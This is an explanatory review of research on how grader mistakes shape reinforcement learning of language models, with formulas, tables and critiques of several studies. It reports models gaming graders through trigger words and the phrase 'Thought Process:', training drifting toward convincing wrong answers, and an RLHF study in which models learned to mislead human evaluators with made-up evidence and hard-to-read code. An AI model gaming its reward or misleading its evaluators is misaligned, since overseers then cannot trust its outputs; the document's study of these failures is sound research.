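*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a grader's mistakes affect reinforcement learning. Since J is the rate of accepting correct answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones, it is also the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones.

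Subtracting the group's average lowers both rewards equally and leaves this difference unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

expected advantage of correct over wrong answers = J / σ, where σ = √[yield × (1 − yield)].

Rad and colleagues then derive how fast the share of correct answers, p, changes:

change in p per step = η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]².

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because the model can learn only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, and because an adjustment of a given size changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

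Everything in the formula except J is positive (unless p is 0 or 1), so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. Accuracy rises if J is above zero, falls if J is below zero, and only drifts at random if J is zero. A model that never answers a question correctly can't improve on it, however good the grader is.

The table shows the gap J / σ for the three graders at different levels of difficulty.

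| Grader | J | 10% of answers correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Expert A | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 0.68 | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.62 |

On the hard question, the novice accepts 53% of answers and Expert A accepts 19%. Expert A's verdicts therefore vary less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the gap larger. On the easy question, the novice's verdicts vary less, which enlarges the novice's gap. The gap figures assume large groups. With eight answers per group, the gaps on the hard question are 0.63 for the novice and 0.72 for Expert A.

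Discrimination matters more than threshold here. According to the formula, the novice and Expert A would take equally long to raise a model from 10% correct to 90%, though Expert A would reach 50% about 14% sooner. Expert B would take half as long as either.

Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate", because any J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy. This holds only if training continues long enough and nothing holds the model back. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original version. Training then settles where the penalty balances the rewards:

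log-odds of p − log-odds of p₀ = (η / β) × (J / σ) × p(1 − p),

where p₀ is the original share of correct answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts at 10% correct and η / β is 10. Training would then level off at 36% with the novice's verdicts, 40% with Expert A's, 69% with Expert B's and 83% with a perfect grader's. With a penalty, both discrimination and threshold affect the final accuracy.

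### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. Automated tests checked each program, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the verdicts to set the error rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| H | F | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
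| 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the sign of J. However, the small negative J in the last row should have caused only a slow decline, not a collapse. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and gave no reward. That would have added false rejections and lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones.

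In the two rows with a J of 0.3, one grader is extremely skeptical, catching every wrong program but rejecting 70% of the correct ones, and the other is extremely lenient. The skeptical grader produced a gain of 3.2 percentage points and the lenient one a gain of 1.8, so false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

Rad and colleagues link this result to their formula for late training, but that formula favors the lenient grader, which makes no false rejections and did worse. The difference in J / σ at the start of training fits the result better. With 12.8% of answers correct, J / σ is 1.56 for the skeptical grader and 0.68 for the lenient one. With the study's groups of eight, the values are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60 (calculated here). The skeptical grader may therefore have an advantage only on hard problems, since the formula predicts that the lenient grader would train the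 model faster on problems it usually solves.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of the two error rates, each from 5% to 50%, on a different set of Python problems. The design of the experiment prevents it from showing which error is worse. For each group of answers, the software randomly decided whether to reject all the correct ones and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every answer in the group received the same reward and the model learned nothing from it. If both happened, every verdict was reversed.

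The verdicts were therefore intact with probability H(1 − F) and reversed with probability F(1 − H). The difference between these probabilities is J, and swapping the two error rates changes neither probability. The results look symmetrical, as this predicts. With one training run per combination, the average score was 88.7% when false rejections were more common and 88.1% when false acceptances were more common.

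*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in this kind of training, describes an apparent exception to the prediction for a J of zero. In one of those studies, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of math problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse.

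Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think a limit on the size of each update strengthened useful habits the model already had. Others point to evidence that the model had memorized many of the test problems. Either way, a rise in a model's score doesn't prove that the grader's verdicts were informative.

### Random and systematic errors

J describes how often a grader is wrong, but two graders with the same H and F can make very different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi call errors random if every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce a feature that gets wrong answers accepted, but it can't learn to cause random errors.

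The review's main conclusion is that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final math score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Systematic false acceptances can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When an error occurred only half the time its trigger appeared, the model did not exploit it, because the trigger brought too little extra reward.

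Whether a model exploits such a weakness also depends on whether it ever produces the trigger. In another study in the review, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". But when a set of programming tests wrongly passed some programs, the model's rewards rose without affecting its accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

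Systematic false rejections are usually less dangerous than false acceptances, since they withhold rewards from good answers rather than giving them to bad ones. They can still change a model's behavior in odd ways. One model learned to answer in Chinese when a grader rejected answers in English.

Even random errors that occur at the same rate can do different amounts of harm. Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of verdicts in several ways, which gives a J of 0.8 each time. Qwen3 8B's best score was 90.0% with no flips, 89.1% when they flipped the verdicts on whole groups of answers to the same question, and 86.4% when they flipped verdicts on individual answers. Flipping a whole group reverses what the model learns from that question but leaves the other 90% of groups intact. Flipping individual verdicts scrambles the comparisons within many groups. Most of these results rest on only one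 or two runs per model, but a second model showed the same order.

The graders in these experiments were mostly programs or AI models, so applying the results to human experts is an inference. The formula for J / σ works for any grader with known error rates, but an expert's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a question, whereas an expert with a misconception about a topic will probably make the same mistake each time. Experts who dislike an unfamiliar notation will reject it consistently, and the model can learn to avoid it.

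Experts also rarely grade enough answers to provide every reward, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate a smaller set of human judgments. The reward model can copy the experts' systematic errors and add its own.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

A grader's d' can change during training because it depends partly on the answers being graded, and training favors wrong answers that the grader fails to catch. Developers may miss this change if they measure d' only before training and assume that it will stay the same.

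Suppose Expert B grades a model whose answers are 50% correct, 49% wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% wrong in a way that Expert B finds convincing. Expert B accepts 84% of the correct answers, 16% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of the convincing wrong ones. On this set, Expert B's d' is 1.93, close to the original 1.99. Suppose also that each round of training changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often Expert B accepts it. This rule is simpler than GRPO but favors answers in the same way.

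| Round | Correct answers | Accepted by Expert B | H on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 8% |
| 20 | 81% | 86% | 5% |
| 32 | 49% | 90% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 94% | 5% |

Training works well at first because it removes the ordinary wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining wrong answers are convincing ones, which Expert B accepts more often than correct answers. J is now negative, so accuracy falls even as the acceptance rate keeps rising. Expert B's ability has not changed, and a repeat of the original test would still give a d' of 1.93.

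Something similar may have happened when Plesner and colleagues used a small AI model, Qwen3 4B, as the grader. The rewards rose during training, while the true score peaked early and then fell. The best true score was 70.4%, compared with 87.1% when a larger AI model did the grading. Each result comes from a single run, and the rewards and true scores come from different problems, so this evidence is only suggestive.

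A better model's answers can also be harder to grade even if the model was never trained against the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI grader without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The grader also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, compared with under 1% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter.

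### Training a model on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its answers harder for people to judge. They trained one model, now long outdated, to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs.

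The researchers used proxies for human judgment as rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

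With the first reward model, the evaluators' error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and their catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. With the second, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, and on programming it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models' accuracy barely changed.

The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If about half of the answers were correct, their J was about −0.17, and using their verdicts as rewards would have made the model less accurate.

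Because the error rate combines both kinds of mistake, F can be calculated from the error rate, H and the share of correct answers. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) puts that share at about 52% before training and 50% after for reading with the second reward model, and at about 35% before training for programming. The table uses these figures, on the assumption that the share for programming stayed the same after training.

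| Task | Error rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, before training | 40.8% | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Reading, after | 48.2% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Programming, before | 31.3% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Programming, after | 45.7% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

Discrimination fell sharply on both tasks, and the evaluators became more lenient, especially on reading. The values are approximate, partly because Wen and colleagues measured false acceptances only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Estimating F from their approval rates instead gives similar declines in d'.

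The evaluators' explanations suggest why. After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model's code was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it doesn't show whether these changes would have misled experts less often.

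Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they found serious problems with the experiment. The software had cut the reading passages so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passages. A grader without the passages has little basis for telling correct answers from wrong ones, so its J is probably near zero. The model being trained could therefore increase its reward by sounding persuasive, but hardly at all by being right.

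When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages for the second reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as rewards rose, so the shortened passages can't fully explain the original result.

They did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the first reward model or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. The original study still shows that two sets of answers with about the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well people judge them, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback causes the difference.

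### When people prefer wrong answers

J can be negative even if no one has trained the model against its graders. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

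When the AI gave only an answer, people agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the correct ones. Treating disagreement as rejection gives these figures for each type of response:

| What the AI provided | H | F | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.11 | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 0.32 | 0.27 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
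| Answer, explanation and sources | 0.23 | 0.20 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.79 |

The first J is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It makes sense because the researchers chose questions on which most people already leaned toward the wrong answer, so a correct answer from the AI looked wrong to them.

Adding an explanation mainly made people more lenient. Adding links to sources raised J to about zero or slightly above, even though people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time. The positive values are small enough to be due to chance.

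GRPO compares answers to the same question, so its training signal depends on J for each question, and an average can hide questions where J is negative. Suppose a grader has a J of 0.6 on four fifths of the questions and −0.1 on the rest. The overall J is 0.46, but training would still push the model toward wrong answers on a fifth of the questions. Experts could be especially valuable on those questions if they know that the popular answer is wrong. This study can't show how much experts would help because its participants were members of the public.

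### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If developers know a grader's H and F, they can adjust the rewards to remove the average effect of random errors. The corrected reward is

(reward − (1 − H)) / J.

This reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the same as a perfect grader's. An acceptance from the novice becomes a reward of +1.47, and a rejection becomes −1.47. For Expert A, the values are +2.47 and −0.47. Expert A's rejections count for less because Expert A rejects so many correct answers.

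The correction makes the average reward correct but increases the noise. When half of the answers are correct, the novice's corrected rewards have a standard deviation of 1.38, compared with 0.74 for Expert B's. It therefore takes about 3.5 times as many verdicts from the novice to estimate an average reward with the same precision. The noise grows without limit as J approaches zero.

The correction is also sensitive to errors in H and F. If developers test the novice on 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, the estimate of J has a standard error of about 0.14. The true multiplier, 1 / J, is 2.9, but an estimate of J one standard error too high or too low would give a multiplier of about 2 or 5, respectively.

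If developers applied this correction before the third step, GRPO would cancel it, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any constant shift and rescaling. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers therefore apply it after that step. They also describe a second method that needs only the false rejection rate. A small AI model keeps the estimate of that rate current by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers during training.

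In a test where the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, the second method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. The gains were smaller with the natural errors of real graders. This group of methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 points in another.

Both methods assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected and that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. The second method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one had tested either method against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Neither method could remove the convincing wrong answers in the Expert B example, because applying the same correction to every accepted answer still leaves those wrong answers with the highest average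 reward.

Finding such errors requires a more reliable grader, which may have to check answers often. In the arithmetic experiments, using a fully reliable grader on every tenth training step was enough to make an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required using that grader on every second step, and even then the model continued to produce the trigger.

Experts might fill this role when there is no answer key, but their error rates could also change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.
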